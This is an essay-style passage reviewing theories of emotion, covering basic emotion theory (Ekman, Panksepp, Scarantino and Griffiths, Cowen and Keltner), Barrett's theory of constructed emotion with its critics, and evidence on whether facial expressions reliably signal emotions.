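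Ekman's 1992 list consisted of anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, with contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment, awe, excitement and interest as possible additions. By 1999 his list had fifteen emotions, including relief and pride in achievement but not surprise. Izard's 2007 list had six: interest, joy, sadness, anger, disgust and fear. Pleasant emotions cause much of the difficulty in settling on a list. Relief and excitement feel very different, but people show both with the same smile, which tightens the skin around the eyes. Ekman considered treating all such states as forms of enjoyment, but said researchers would first have to find that these states share bodily changes and triggers.

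### How the theory allows for variation

Ekman describes each basic emotion as a *family* of related states, with a theme and variations. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen identified more than 60 angry expressions. In all of them the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten, but the lips may press together or open in a square. Ekman suggests that evolution produced the themes, while learning, temperament and circumstances produced the variations. He also claims that every instance of an emotion contains its theme and that the families do not have fuzzy boundaries.

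People may also hide what they feel. *Display rules* are social conventions about showing emotion, such as looking sad at funerals and smiling at parties. In a frequently cited study, Japanese and American participants made similar faces when they watched a disgusting film alone, but different faces with someone else present. Ekman concluded that people showed the evolved expressions in private and that cultural rules altered them in company.

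In a published exchange, *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), the psychologist James Russell objected that the researchers had not said in advance what the Japanese rule was. Their only evidence for a rule was that the predicted expression failed to appear. The two groups might instead have felt different emotions or attended to different things. Similarly, Russell objected that when fear mixes with anger, the theory does not predict whether the eyebrows go up or down, or whether the person attacks or runs away. His criticism is fair, but researchers could answer it by asking people what their society expects in a given setting and predicting their expressions before filming them.

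Ekman classifies longer-lasting states as something other than emotions. He counts irritation as a mood, and love and hatred as emotional attitudes. Grief and jealousy are *emotional plots*, which specify a cast and a story within which several short emotions occur. A grieving person, for example, has lost someone they were attached to, and may feel sadness, fear and anger at different moments. Ekman would therefore describe Othello's jealousy as a plot, whereas Griffiths considers it a complex emotion. Ekman concludes from this classification that there are no "non-basic" emotions. Guilt is an awkward case because he lists it as a possible basic emotion. He would have to describe the spouse's guilt over the failing marriage as a long series of brief episodes, or else as a mood.

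Izard did allow for non-basic emotions, which he called *emotion schemas*. In a schema, an emotion interacts with perception and thought. Frustration at a physical obstacle can cause basic anger, while anger about the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a schema that depends on a person's beliefs and culture. Izard thought the feeling of anger was the same in both.

### Panksepp's circuits

Jaak Panksepp, whose research Charland used, developed a separate version of the theory by studying mammals' brains. In 2007 he listed seven basic emotional networks, which he named in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. Charland's list has joy and distress where this one has fear and panic. The inherited circuits need not all operate from birth. For example, fear appears very early, and lust appears at a later, predictable stage of development.

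Only anger and fear clearly appear on both Panksepp's list and Ekman's 1992 list. Ekman includes disgust and surprise, which Panksepp leaves out, while Panksepp's CARE and LUST have no obvious counterparts among Ekman's six. Ekman began with signals that people recognise in one another, whereas Panksepp looked for brain circuits. A circuit that organises nursing or mating might have no facial expression of its own, and several circuits might contribute to one expression. Evidence against universal facial expressions would therefore weaken Panksepp's version less than Ekman's.

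### Three senses of "basic"

Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner argued in 1990 that "there is no coherent nontrivial notion of basic emotion". They reasoned that if basic emotions existed, theorists would not disagree so much about which ones they are. They also complained that some lists contained states that are not emotions, such as interest and surprise. They proposed that researchers study the components of emotions instead.

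Scarantino and Griffiths reply that theorists use "basic" in three senses, which Ortony and Turner had already distinguished. Some lists of basic emotions differ because they list different things, and others because the evidence is incomplete. Fear and anger appear on nearly all lists of evolved emotions. Theories of emotion in general disagree about whether interest and surprise are emotions, so this is not a special problem for basic emotion theory.

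A category is *conceptually basic* if it belongs to the level at which people most readily classify things. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued that "chair" is such a category. Adults name a chair as a chair faster than as furniture, and children learn "chair" before "furniture". "Anger" seems to sit at a similar level, between "emotion" and "annoyance", and a 1987 study by Phillip Shaver and colleagues put anger, sadness, love, fear and joy there. Ortony and Turner objected that people can picture a chair but can't picture anger, only an angry person. Scarantino and Griffiths answer that an image of an angry person is an image of anger, just as an image of a red object is an image of redness. Conceptual basicness concerns how people sort emotions, not what produces them.

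An emotion is *biologically basic* if it has an evolutionary origin and distinctive biological markers, such as the characteristics on Ekman's list. Having evolved to deal with a fundamental life-task is not enough, because hunger and thirst did too. The idea of a life-task also doesn't clearly exclude grief and hatred, which arguably solve problems of social life.

An emotion is *psychologically basic* if it neither contains another emotion nor is a type of another emotion. Annoyance, for example, is not basic because it is a type of anger. Ortony and Turner argued that anger is not basic either, because it contains displeasure. Scarantino and Griffiths regard displeasure as an affective state but not an emotion, so anger could contain displeasure and still be psychologically basic. They add that a natural kind can have parts. Water, for example, consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and all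 three are kinds in chemistry.

An emotion can be basic in one of these senses without being basic in the others. Distinguishing the senses answers the charge of incoherence, but Ortony and Turner also questioned the biological markers. They noted that people can be angry without looking angry and occasionally cry for joy, and inferred that facial expressions are "a guide rather than a guarantee". They said the same of changes in the brain and the autonomic nervous system.

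### Basic and non-basic anger

Scarantino and Griffiths agree with critics that everyday emotion categories such as anger have no expression, bodily change, brain activity or feeling that occurs in all cases of the emotion and only in those cases. They also agree that in many episodes, the responses that supposedly belong together do not occur together. But they think these points refute only the claim that anger as a whole is biologically basic.

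Some episodes do fit Ekman's description. Scarantino and Griffiths give the example of the fear people feel when they suddenly lose their footing or support. Scarantino also cites the anger of babies when someone holds their arms down, which researchers have observed as early as the fifth month. Scarantino and Griffiths propose writing "anger" with a subscript B to refer only to the biologically basic cases.

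This extends Griffiths's argument from emotion in general to anger, which he already suspected included more than one kind. Anger is conceptually basic, but only some of the states the word covers are biologically basic. A physiologist who studied only sudden anger, like that of the man in the nightclub queue, would therefore have little basis for predicting how years of resentment affect a person's heart.

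Scarantino and Griffiths also change the criteria for a basic emotion. Ekman had inconsistently denied that any one marker was essential while holding that each emotion must have its own pattern of brain activity. Scarantino and Griffiths propose instead that basic anger is a homeostatic property cluster, and compare it to the category of tropical rainforest. Such forests tend to have many species, a closed canopy and poor soil, but a forest can lack one of these and still be a rainforest. Basic emotions should vary too, since one life-task can call for different responses. For example, an animal in danger may do better to freeze than to run.

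Scarantino and Griffiths argue that the theory could be proved wrong even though it allows so many exceptions. They say it would fail if episodes with many of the markers turned out to have little else in common, for example in the brain. This tests the theory only if researchers pick out episodes by some of the markers and then look for others. If they counted as basic only episodes that showed the whole pattern, they could never find an exception.

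### Redrawing the categories

In 2012 Scarantino argued that every scientific definition of anger, whether biological or social, has trouble covering all the cases. Averill defined anger as a social role that people adopt to justify aggression. This fits the "wild pig" behaviour of the Gururumba people of New Guinea, in which a man becomes aggressive in a ritualised way and his neighbours believe that a dead person's spirit has bitten him. It usually affects newly married men who have just taken on communal duties, and the elders respond by reducing those duties. Averill's definition does not cover a baby who gets angry when someone holds its arms. Ekman's biological definition covers the baby but not the Gururumba man.

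Scarantino thinks that theorists have protected their definitions in two ways. Ekman said that awkward cases such as grief are not emotions, so they can never count as evidence against his definition. Izard looked for something that all cases of anger share and settled on the feeling. But how an episode feels depends on what happens in it, and Scarantino sees no reason for anger with a racing heart and a scowl to feel the same as anger without them. Even if all cases of anger did feel the same, some emotions, such as pleasure at another person's misfortune, seem to exist only as schemas.

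His solution is to separate two tasks that theorists have tried to do at once. One is to describe how people use the word "anger". The other is to draw up categories that are useful for science, which may cover only part of what people call anger. A new category must meet two conditions:

- Its members must share important properties because of some causal mechanism, and it must be the largest group that does so. "Tigers in the western hemisphere" would fail, because tigers elsewhere share the same properties.
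- People must already use the word "anger" for all or most of its members. Otherwise it may be a good scientific category, but it is not a kind of anger.

Several categories could meet both conditions, so there could be several good scientific definitions of anger, as there are of memory. Scarantino leaves open whether scientists should use modified names such as "basic anger" or invent new ones. Russell and other psychologists also deny that anger is a natural kind but, unlike Scarantino, they look for kinds only among its ingredients, such as pleasantness and arousal. Scarantino does not claim that any existing definition meets his conditions, and finding one that does is harder than setting the conditions.

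### More emotions, with gradients between them

Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro have revised the theory in the opposite direction. They include about 20 emotions and have dropped the word "basic", because they think all emotions have distinct profiles and serve some evolutionary function. They also look for signals beyond the face. A proud person smiles, but also tilts their head back and expands their posture. People can communicate gratitude by touch, although studies have found no distinct face or voice for it. Keltner and Cordaro also count love as an emotion, because brief experiences of it have their own signals, triggers and hormonal changes. They admit that claims about 20 states face more contradictions and need more qualifications than claims about six.

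Keltner and Alan Cowen proposed an even higher number in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They took 34 possible emotions from the work of leading theorists and used keywords for each to find 2,185 short videos online. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reused the data, 853 people rated the videos. Some said which of the 34 emotions each clip had made them feel, and others rated the clips on 14 scales. Between 9 and 17 people rated each clip.

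Cowen and Keltner then used a statistical method that splits the raters in half and looks for patterns of answers that recur in both halves. They found 27 reliable dimensions, among them admiration, adoration, aesthetic appreciation and amusement. They also found that many of the categories of reported experience shade into one another. If evolved emotions have the same structure as these reports, the boundaries between emotion families are fuzzy, which Ekman denied.

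Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* that the number 27 depends heavily on the method. In an earlier study, two of them used the same videos, along with written stories and real events, and asked people to rate their feelings on 28 scales. For the videos, they found only three dimensions: pleasantness, arousal and one they called "generalizability". They kept the dimensions that explained most of the variation in the ratings, whereas Cowen and Keltner kept every statistically reliable dimension, however little it added. Both choices are defensible, but Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues have objected that Cowen and Keltner's method may mainly show how well people's answers fit the categories they were offered.

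Lin and colleagues also note that Ekman studied facial signals, Russell studied the meanings of words, and Cowen studied reports of experience. Cowen and Keltner's result is good evidence that people can reliably distinguish many more than six feelings. But people could learn to distinguish admiration from adoration even if the same mechanism produced both, so the result does not show that there are 27 natural kinds.

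### What each version predicts

Suppose researchers recorded people's faces, voices, bodies and brain activity during several hundred episodes that they called anger. Some last seconds, like the one in the nightclub queue, and others are part of a long resentment.

Under Ekman's version, all episodes of real anger should share a common core, including a pattern of brain activity that other emotions lack. They should also have a recognisable expression unless the feeling is too weak or the person suppresses it. Long resentments should be either series of short bursts of anger or moods. Izard would expect automatic episodes to differ from those that depend on thought, but the feeling to be the same in both. Keltner and Cordaro predict looser patterns that vary with the person and the situation and include the voice, posture and touch as well as the face.

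Panksepp's version of basic emotion theory predicts that the circuits active in human rage correspond to circuits in rats, and that interfering with them has similar effects in both species. If human anger did not depend on such circuits, his theory would fail even if angry people consistently scowled.

Scarantino and Griffiths predict that only some of the episodes will closely resemble one another. The quick, automatic ones should also share other properties that the rest lack, such as patterns of brain activity. Finding resentful people with calm faces and steady pulses would be evidence against Ekman's version unless he could reclassify their state, but Scarantino and Griffiths expect such cases.

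Cowen and Keltner's study supports the prediction that new participants watching new videos will draw the same distinctions, and will describe some clips as partly one emotion and partly another. It supports no prediction about the brain. A fairer test would let participants answer in their own words or sort the clips without words, so that the result could not come from the researchers' list of 34 emotions.

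## The theory of constructed emotion

According to the *theory of constructed emotion*, the brain makes each instance of emotion by applying learned concepts to bodily sensation in context, and it has no separate machinery for fear or for anger. Classifying is therefore part of the mechanism that produces an emotion. Basic emotion theorists, by contrast, assume that an episode is fear or anger because of the mechanism behind it, whether or not anyone classifies it that way.

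Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who developed the theory, came to it through a series of failed experiments. As a graduate student, she tried to replicate the standard finding that people feel depressed when they fall short of their own ideals and anxious when they fall short of other people's. She recalls in *Lisa Feldman Barrett*, an interview by Scarantino (2014), that all eight of her experiments failed, with most participants reporting both feelings or neither. She began to study how finely people distinguish their feelings, which she calls *emotional granularity*. To test whether the finer distinctions were accurate, she needed an objective sign of each emotion, but neither earlier reviews of research on faces, bodies and brains nor her own review found one. She concluded that emotion science had to explain a paradox, in which people experience anger, sadness and fear as distinct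 states but scientists cannot reliably tell them apart by measurement.

### From core affect to concepts

Barrett built on the work of James Russell, who proposed in 2003 that people construct emotions out of *core affect*. This is a feeling that is always present, and it is more or less pleasant and more or less activated. Someone dozing in the sun feels pleasant and inactive, while someone waiting for exam results may feel unpleasant and highly activated. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so core affect alone does not distinguish them. In Russell's account, people also attribute the feeling to something and classify it by its resemblance to a typical case of fear or anger. Kurth (2018), in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?*, points out that on this approach it does not matter what caused the core affect. A racing heart could become fear whether a bear or a flight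 of stairs set it off. (Whether core affect is itself a single kind of state is a further question.)

Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, distinguish Russell's psychological approach from social ones like Averill's, in which the ingredients of an emotion are roles, values and other people's behaviour. In 2006 Barrett combined the two in her *conceptual act theory*, in which the mind turns core affect into an emotion by categorising it with a concept that suits the situation. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, people learn such concepts from their own experiences, other people, or both. By 2017 Barrett had added an account of how the brain predicts sensations and had renamed her theory the theory of constructed emotion. She thinks emotions resemble memories, which most psychologists believe people reassemble each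 time they remember.

### One racing heart, two emotions

Barrett has used bees as an example. Suppose a bee once stung a woman badly, and she now hears a buzz near her ear in a garden. In the current version of the theory, her brain is already preparing her body before she has identified the bee. Common sense suggests a different order, in which she notices the bee, becomes afraid, and then feels her heart race.

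Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, give the most recent account of the steps, though they apply it mainly to cats. The brain's basic task is *allostasis*, anticipating what the body will need and preparing to supply it. To do this, it continually draws on past occasions that resemble the present one. For the woman in the garden, these might include the day of the sting and other times she had to get away from something.

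The brain first assembles a plan for action from these memories. It sends commands that speed up the heart and ready the muscles to run or wave the arms. It also sends copies of these commands to its sensory areas, where they serve as predictions of what she is about to see, hear and feel, including the pounding in her chest.

Signals then arrive from her eyes, ears, skin and heart. Only those that do not match her brain's predictions need further processing. These *prediction errors* travel back and can change the plan. If the buzz comes from a neighbour's hedge trimmer, the errors will be large and the preparations will stop. If it comes from a bee, the signals confirm one of several possible plans. Her brain has then categorised her racing heart as part of a threat to escape from, so she feels afraid and steps back.

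In this account, the concept of fear is a group of past occasions that the brain treats as equivalent for its present purpose. The brain would draw on a different group before a job interview than in another situation.

Barrett's 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, quoted in seba.health's *Constructed Emotion*, gives an example in which the same bodily sensations might become excitement during a fascinating film about the lives of bees. If the woman were watching such a film, her brain would draw on past occasions when she sat still and enjoyed what she saw, so it would not prepare her to flee, and her fast heartbeat would become part of being absorbed. The user in the introduction had a racing heart during a ghost story. On this theory, her pulse did not belong to any emotion until her brain had categorised it, so it was not a sign of fear that contradicted her own report.

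The body's state can also change how a person interprets events outside the body. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) gives the example of a scratch on the leg. A calm person in a safe place ignores it. A person walking through tall grass somewhere unfamiliar, whose heart is already beating faster, takes the same scratch for an insect bite or a snake.

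### What the latest version changes

In the 2006 version of the theory, core affect came first and the concept came second. Barrett and Lida write that in the updated view, emotions "do not arise from categorizing affect". The brain instead computes pleasantness and activation as features while making sense of its signals. Consistent with this change, Barrett and Miller list pleasure, pain, threat and reward as abstract features that summarise many detailed signals.

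Barrett and Miller also extend the theory to all categorisation. They argue that the brain has no stored idea of a cat and instead constructs a category for the occasion, so a cat as a pet belongs to a different category from a cat as a mouser. In the traditional view, the brain detects features such as fur and whiskers, combines them, and matches the result to a stored idea. In their account, constructing a category starts in the limbic areas of the cortex, which help control the internal organs. They cite evidence that roughly 90% of the connections in the brain's main visual area carry signals back from other parts of the brain, while only a minority carry signals from the eyes. They also cite recordings in which slower brain rhythms, associated with goals and context, restrain the faster ones associated with incoming sensation.

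This is good evidence that expectations shape perception from an early stage, but much weaker evidence about emotion, which the article mentions only briefly. Counting connections does not show whether the signals they carry amount to a category of fear, and Barrett and Miller present the limbic starting point as a hypothesis. Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist who welcomed their framework, told Quanta Magazine that treating the limbic core as the source of the predictions departs from most research on visual categorisation. Barrett said that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary.

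Even if episodes of anger are constructed, they could be alike enough to form a natural kind. Cats resemble one another because of their ancestry, regardless of how people categorise them. If the theory is true, the resemblance among episodes of anger depends instead on how similar people's concepts, bodies and circumstances are.

### "Anger" as a varied population

Barrett argues that episodes of anger are too varied to form a natural kind. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), she describes a driver who speeds up and shakes a fist, someone who seethes quietly in a boardroom, and a child who scowls and throws a toy. People see all three as angry, and scientists have assumed that a single mechanism must be responsible. Barrett calls this an error of *arbitrary aggregation*, a phrase she takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. People group the episodes together out of perceptual habit,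 but the episodes need not share a cause.

Barrett makes this criticism of some appraisal theories as well as of basic emotion theory. A theorist who holds that a certain evaluation sets off anger will count episodes both with and without raised blood pressure as anger, because they began with the same evaluation, but still assumes an anger mechanism.

Barrett's alternative borrows from Darwin's idea of a species as a population of individuals that differ from one another. The average member is a statistical summary that no actual member need match. In *Three Principles of Psychological Construction* (2013), she describes each emotion category as a folk category whose instances vary physically because each is adapted to its situation. On this view, no physical pattern, or "fingerprint", identifies anger. The scowling, shouting person people imagine when they think of anger is a stereotype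 and may not be common. Barrett told Scarantino that different combinations of general-purpose systems, such as those for attention and sensing the body, can produce instances of the same emotion.

In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, Barrett argues that instances of anger don't share a single function either, since anger can serve to overcome an obstacle, win a competition, deal with an unfair person, appear powerful or even understand oneself. She thinks researchers choose one of these functions and then treat it as a discovery. Someone who gives a rat an electric shock and measures how long it freezes learns about fear only if they have already decided that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing.

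How much this variation proves depends on the definition of a natural kind. In her 2006 paper, Barrett requires all instances of a kind to share a set of features or to come from the same underlying cause. Boyd's account is less strict about shared features, and Scarantino and Griffiths apply it only to basic anger. Finding that many angry people do not scowl would therefore refute the view Barrett describes but not theirs. Barrett regards subdividing an emotion in this way as a standard way of protecting a theory from contrary evidence. That complaint would be fair if Scarantino and Griffiths kept subdividing after each failure, but they have said in advance what would count against their view.

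### Barrett's question and Griffiths's

Griffiths asked whether emotion as a whole is a natural kind, and Barrett asked whether anger, sadness and fear are. Barrett notes this difference in a footnote, where she reads Griffiths as rejecting the general category but assuming, like many emotion researchers, that particular types of emotion are given by nature. Her reading is right about his affect programs, which he does treat as kinds, but misleading about anger in the everyday sense, which he suspects is a mixture.

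Griffiths and Barrett also have opposite reasons for doubting that emotion in general is a kind. Griffiths thinks too many different mechanisms produce the states people call emotions. Barrett thinks the processes that produce emotions also produce memories, perceptions and thoughts, so a theory of emotion would have nothing specific to emotion to describe. A psychologist who accepted her view would expect findings about how people learn and apply concepts to hold for guilt and fright, but also for recognising a cat.

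The dispute with basic emotion theorists may be narrower than it looks. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that basic emotion theorists concentrate on how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory focuses more on what causes them in the moment. Both sides largely agree that emotions help by producing the best response to a specific situation. The difference in focus does not resolve their disagreement about anger, because an inherited anger circuit would also be a cause in the moment.

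### Infants, animals and missing words

If an emotion requires a concept, a creature without the concept of fear cannot make itself afraid. Pober (2018), in *What Emotions Really Are (In the Theory of Constructed Emotions)*, explains how Barrett addressed this problem in papers from 2012 onwards. Barrett compared emotions to flowers and weeds, which exist as categories because people classify plants that way. On this view, an animal or young infant that cannot classify itself as afraid can still count as afraid for a person who perceives it that way.

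The theory of constructed emotion allows that animals and infants have feelings. A whimpering dog could have an unpleasant, activated feeling while its brain prepares it to run, even if it lacks the human concept of fear. This bad state would not strictly be an emotion, but anyone who wants to prevent suffering would still have reason to care about it.

In an interview in Nautilus' *How Does Your Brain Know a Cat Is a Cat?*, Barrett said that three-month-old babies already use the sounds of words to form categories. Hearing the same word in different situations prompts a child to look for something those situations have in common. This prompt matters especially for emotions if, as Barrett believes, episodes of anger share no physical feature that the child could notice.

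Adults in different cultures learn different concepts. Pober quotes Barrett's examples:

- The Ilongot of the Philippines have *ligit*, an intense and euphoric aggression that they experience while headhunting.
- Sadness is closer to physical agony for Russian speakers and to loss for Americans.
- Turkish speakers have a single category, *kizginlik*, that includes both what Americans call sadness and what they call anger.

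In Barrett's theory, these are differences in emotion, not just in vocabulary. An American who has never learned the concept of *ligit* may feel aggressive and elated but will not experience *ligit*. However, someone who lacks a word for an emotion may still have the concept. Barrett and Miller describe words as powerful prompts for grouping things together, which does not rule out people grouping experiences they have no name for. The examples could also mean that people everywhere have the same emotions and sort them differently.

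### Does the theory count the right things as emotions?

Barrett and others have accused biological theorists of changing the meaning of everyday words when they restrict "fear" to episodes with certain biological markers. Kurth applies the same standard to the theory of constructed emotion, arguing that it excludes states that people ordinarily call emotions and includes some that people do not.

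The theory seems to exclude unconscious emotions, since it requires a feeling for the concept to apply to. But people often attribute such emotions to others, as in "Bill thinks his book isn't ready, but really he's afraid of criticism." Joseph LeDoux, who now holds a constructionist view, accepts this consequence and calls unconscious emotion a contradiction in terms. Kurth cites experiments in which researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice. The participants denied feeling any emotion, yet those shown happy faces drank more of an unfamiliar drink, and those shown angry faces drank less. Kurth takes this as evidence of unconscious joy and anger. The evidence is weak, because a slight and unnoticed change in pleasantness would have the same effect, and drinking less is not a typical sign of anger.

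Kurth argues that the theory counts too many states as emotions. He imagines ordering a decaffeinated coffee and reading about Donald Trump's foreign policy. He becomes jittery because the barista mistakenly served him regular coffee. If the barista remarks that the article seems to be making him uneasy, Kurth may agree, and the theory then implies that he is afraid. If the barista instead admits the mistake, he is merely over-caffeinated. Kurth finds it odd that a stranger's chance remark could determine whether someone is afraid. He adds that a similar remark could turn a worried mood into an emotion, though most people consider moods and emotions different.

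The updated theory partly answers Kurth, whose target is the view that emotion consists in labelling a feeling that is already there. If the brain categorises its signals while preparing to act, then Bill's brain could treat criticism as a threat and steer him away from it without his noticing. Likewise, the coffee drinker's brain was making predictions before the barista spoke, so the remark would not be the only thing that mattered, though it could still make the difference. Barrett would probably accept that. Some of Kurth's resistance rests on the intuition that emotions are more stable than this, which is the point in dispute.

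### Does labelling change behaviour as it should?

Kurth's second objection is that the theory makes wrong predictions about what emotions do. If applying a concept shapes what a person does next, persuading people that their unease is not anxiety should make them behave less anxiously. Psychologists have tested this by telling nervous public speakers that a pill was causing their unease. A 1988 study found that these speakers stuttered less and showed less apprehension, but studies in 1976 and 1984 found no difference. Even the 1988 result is ambiguous, because thinking about the pill may have distracted people from the speech.

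He also describes experiments in which voters read a made-up news story that challenged their views, reported how it made them feel, and could then follow links to arguments on both sides. Angry people are expected to look for material that defends their position, and anxious people to search more open-mindedly. They did so when the story concerned affirmative action or economic policy, but when it concerned immigration, participants who reported anxiety behaved like those who reported anger.

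A constructionist could answer that people have learned different concepts of anxiety for different topics. Kurth considers this ad hoc, because debates about affirmative action also evoke racial stereotypes but did not have the same effect. He suggests instead that readers of the immigration story were both angry and anxious, that anger influenced their behaviour more, and that they named whichever feeling they noticed. But he offers this only as a possibility, and it is just as ad hoc until someone measures both emotions in the same people.

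Barrett's claim that anger has many functions gives her another reply, because it means that angry people need not all search for information in the same way. But a category with no fixed behaviour is compatible with almost any result. She accuses her opponents of holding a theory that no evidence could refute, so she needs to say in advance which past experiences should lead to which behaviour. Her theory allows this in principle, because researchers could ask people about their earlier experiences of anger and then predict how they will respond to a new provocation.

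### What emotions are if the theory is true

Pober accepts most of the theory but thinks its comparison of emotions with flowers and weeds has absurd consequences. He imagines a patient called Portnoy who tells his therapist that he has been afraid, while the therapist thinks he is angry. If perceiving an emotion in someone else can create it, Portnoy is afraid from his own perspective and angry from the therapist's, and he could have as many emotions as he has observers. He also could not be wrong about his own emotions, even if he turned red and shouted that he was not angry. Pober also thinks that his dog, which hides under the desk and trembles during fireworks, is afraid whether or not anyone is watching.

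He therefore makes several changes to the theory. People create emotions only in themselves, so the therapist attributes anger to Portnoy but doesn't create it. Categorising makes it *seem* to Portnoy that he is angry, but he can refuse to believe it, just as someone who knows that two lines are equal in length can still see one as longer. Finally, mammals are born with a few basic emotion concepts, including fear. Cultures add different associations to these concepts, which explains why sadness differs between Russians and Americans.

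Barrett could accept the first two changes without giving up much. The third would remove much of what separates her from basic emotion theorists, though Pober's innate concept, unlike an affect program, comes with no fixed feeling or behaviour. Barrett could also dispute the claim that either Portnoy or his therapist must be mistaken. She holds that judgements about mental states are valid only to the extent that people agree on them, and Portnoy and his therapist disagree.

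Pober argues that his version of the theory makes emotion a natural kind. On his account, an emotion is an internal state because each person does their own categorising, even if they learned the concepts from others. If emotions instead depended on facts about other people, as being an uncle does, psychologists could not explain them by studying individual minds. All emotions also share a mechanism, categorisation focused on affect, and they all motivate behaviour that helps to meet the body's needs.

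If Pober is right, the theory would support the unity of emotion that Griffiths denied, even though it denies that anger and fear are natural kinds. But one shared process and one shared effect are not much to generalise from, and probably fall short of Griffiths's standard for a natural kind. Pober's argument also depends on the older version of the theory, in which emotions come from categorising affect. He uses this to distinguish emotions from other acts of categorisation, but Barrett no longer holds that view.

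## What faces, bodies and brains show about emotion categories

Basic emotion theorists expect episodes of anger to share signs that other emotions mostly lack, such as a scowl or a certain pattern of heart rate and breathing. Constructionists expect the signs of anger to vary between episodes and to appear in several emotions.

### Reliability and specificity

A scowl would be a poor sign of anger if people were often angry without scowling, or if they often scowled without being angry. The *reliability* of a sign is how often it appears when people have the emotion, and its *specificity* is how rarely it appears when they don't. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces, treats rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence that an expression is a sign of an emotion, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate evidence, and 20 to 39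 per cent as weak evidence.

Suppose an observer watches some office workers at 1,000 separate moments, and they are angry in 100 of them. They scowl in 35 of the angry moments, so the scowl has a reliability of 35 per cent. They also scowl in 90 of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating or confused. They don't scowl in the remaining 810, so the scowl's specificity is 90 per cent. Of the 125 scowls the observer sees, 28 per cent come from angry people. Doubling the reliability to 70 per cent would raise this figure to 44 per cent (70 scowls out of 160). Raising the specificity to 98 per cent instead would raise it to 66 per cent (35 out of 53), because the workers would scowl in only 18 of the other 900 moments.

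The share of scowls that are angry also depends on how common anger is. If the same workers were angry half the time, 78 per cent of their scowls would be angry ones, with no change in reliability or specificity. An experiment that makes half its participants angry can therefore make a sign look more useful than it would be in an ordinary office.

Barrett and colleagues use the term *reverse inference* for judging an emotion from a face. The observer wants to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry, whereas most experiments measure how likely an angry person is to scowl. They add that a finding should hold in different populations and settings, and that researchers need independent evidence that the person really has the emotion. This last requirement is the hardest to meet because no bodily measurement identifies anger with certainty. Researchers instead rely on what participants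 report, or assume that a certain insult makes people angry, so a critic can dispute the result by questioning whether the participants were angry.

### Spontaneous and posed faces

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It lists the visible movements facial muscles can make, such as lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Trained coders mark which movements occur in a video without having to decide what the person feels. In a typical experiment, participants watch something upsetting or amusing and report their emotions, and coders check whether the predicted movements appeared.

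In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of this kind for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about one case in eight (.13). When they also counted partial expressions and studies that used other coding systems, the rate rose to .23. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression averaged .30. Overall, the link was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

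A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It calls the association substantial, up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology.

Both descriptions are accurate, but by different standards. A correlation of .30 means that the strength of an emotion accounts for about 9 per cent (.30 squared) of the variation in its expression. This is good evidence that emotions influence faces, and it meets Griffiths's minimal standard for a natural category, which is better-than-chance prediction. It falls far short of his higher standard, under which a psychologist who knew that someone was angry could confidently predict their facial expression. It is also a problem for Ekman's version of basic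 emotion theory, in which an emotion goes unexpressed only if it is weak or suppressed, because those two exceptions would have to explain most of the cases.

Ekman could reply that emotions in the laboratory are usually weak. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies that help address this objection, because they examined winning judo fighters, who presumably had strong feelings and no need to hide them. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. Many psychologists regard it as the spontaneous expression of happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone, and interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. Some winners may have felt mostly relief or exhaustion, but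 Ekman thought people also show relief with this smile.

These figures measure reliability. Much less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its emotion. The available evidence does not suggest that the Duchenne smile is specific to happiness, since people can produce it on request when they are not happy, and often use it to show friendliness or submission.

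People agree much more closely about what emotional faces are supposed to look like. In one study, students in Canada and Gabon read definitions of ten emotions and posed a face for each that their friends would understand. In another, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short scenarios, such as being insulted, and posed 22 emotions. Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement with the predicted faces for anger, fear and surprise, but weak agreement for disgust and sadness. Although students posed fear much as predicted, in an earlier meta-analysis by Durán and others it was the only emotion whose predicted expression appeared no more often than chance when people actually felt it. The wide-eyed, gasping face may be mainly a shared symbol of fear.

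Many studies of emotion recognition use photographs of posed faces. If viewers in two countries both match a posed scowl to the word "anger", this shows that they share a belief about angry faces, but not that angry people in either country scowl.

### Tests in small-scale societies

Shared beliefs can spread through films and photographs, so researchers have looked for people who had seen few of either. Ekman visited one such group, the Fore of Papua New Guinea, in the 1960s. Steven Byrnes explains the kind of test Ekman used there in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's 2017 book. The researcher tells a story about someone in an emotional situation and asks the listener which of several photographed faces goes with it. If listeners choose the predicted face more often than they would by guessing, facial expressions cannot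 be wholly arbitrary conventions.

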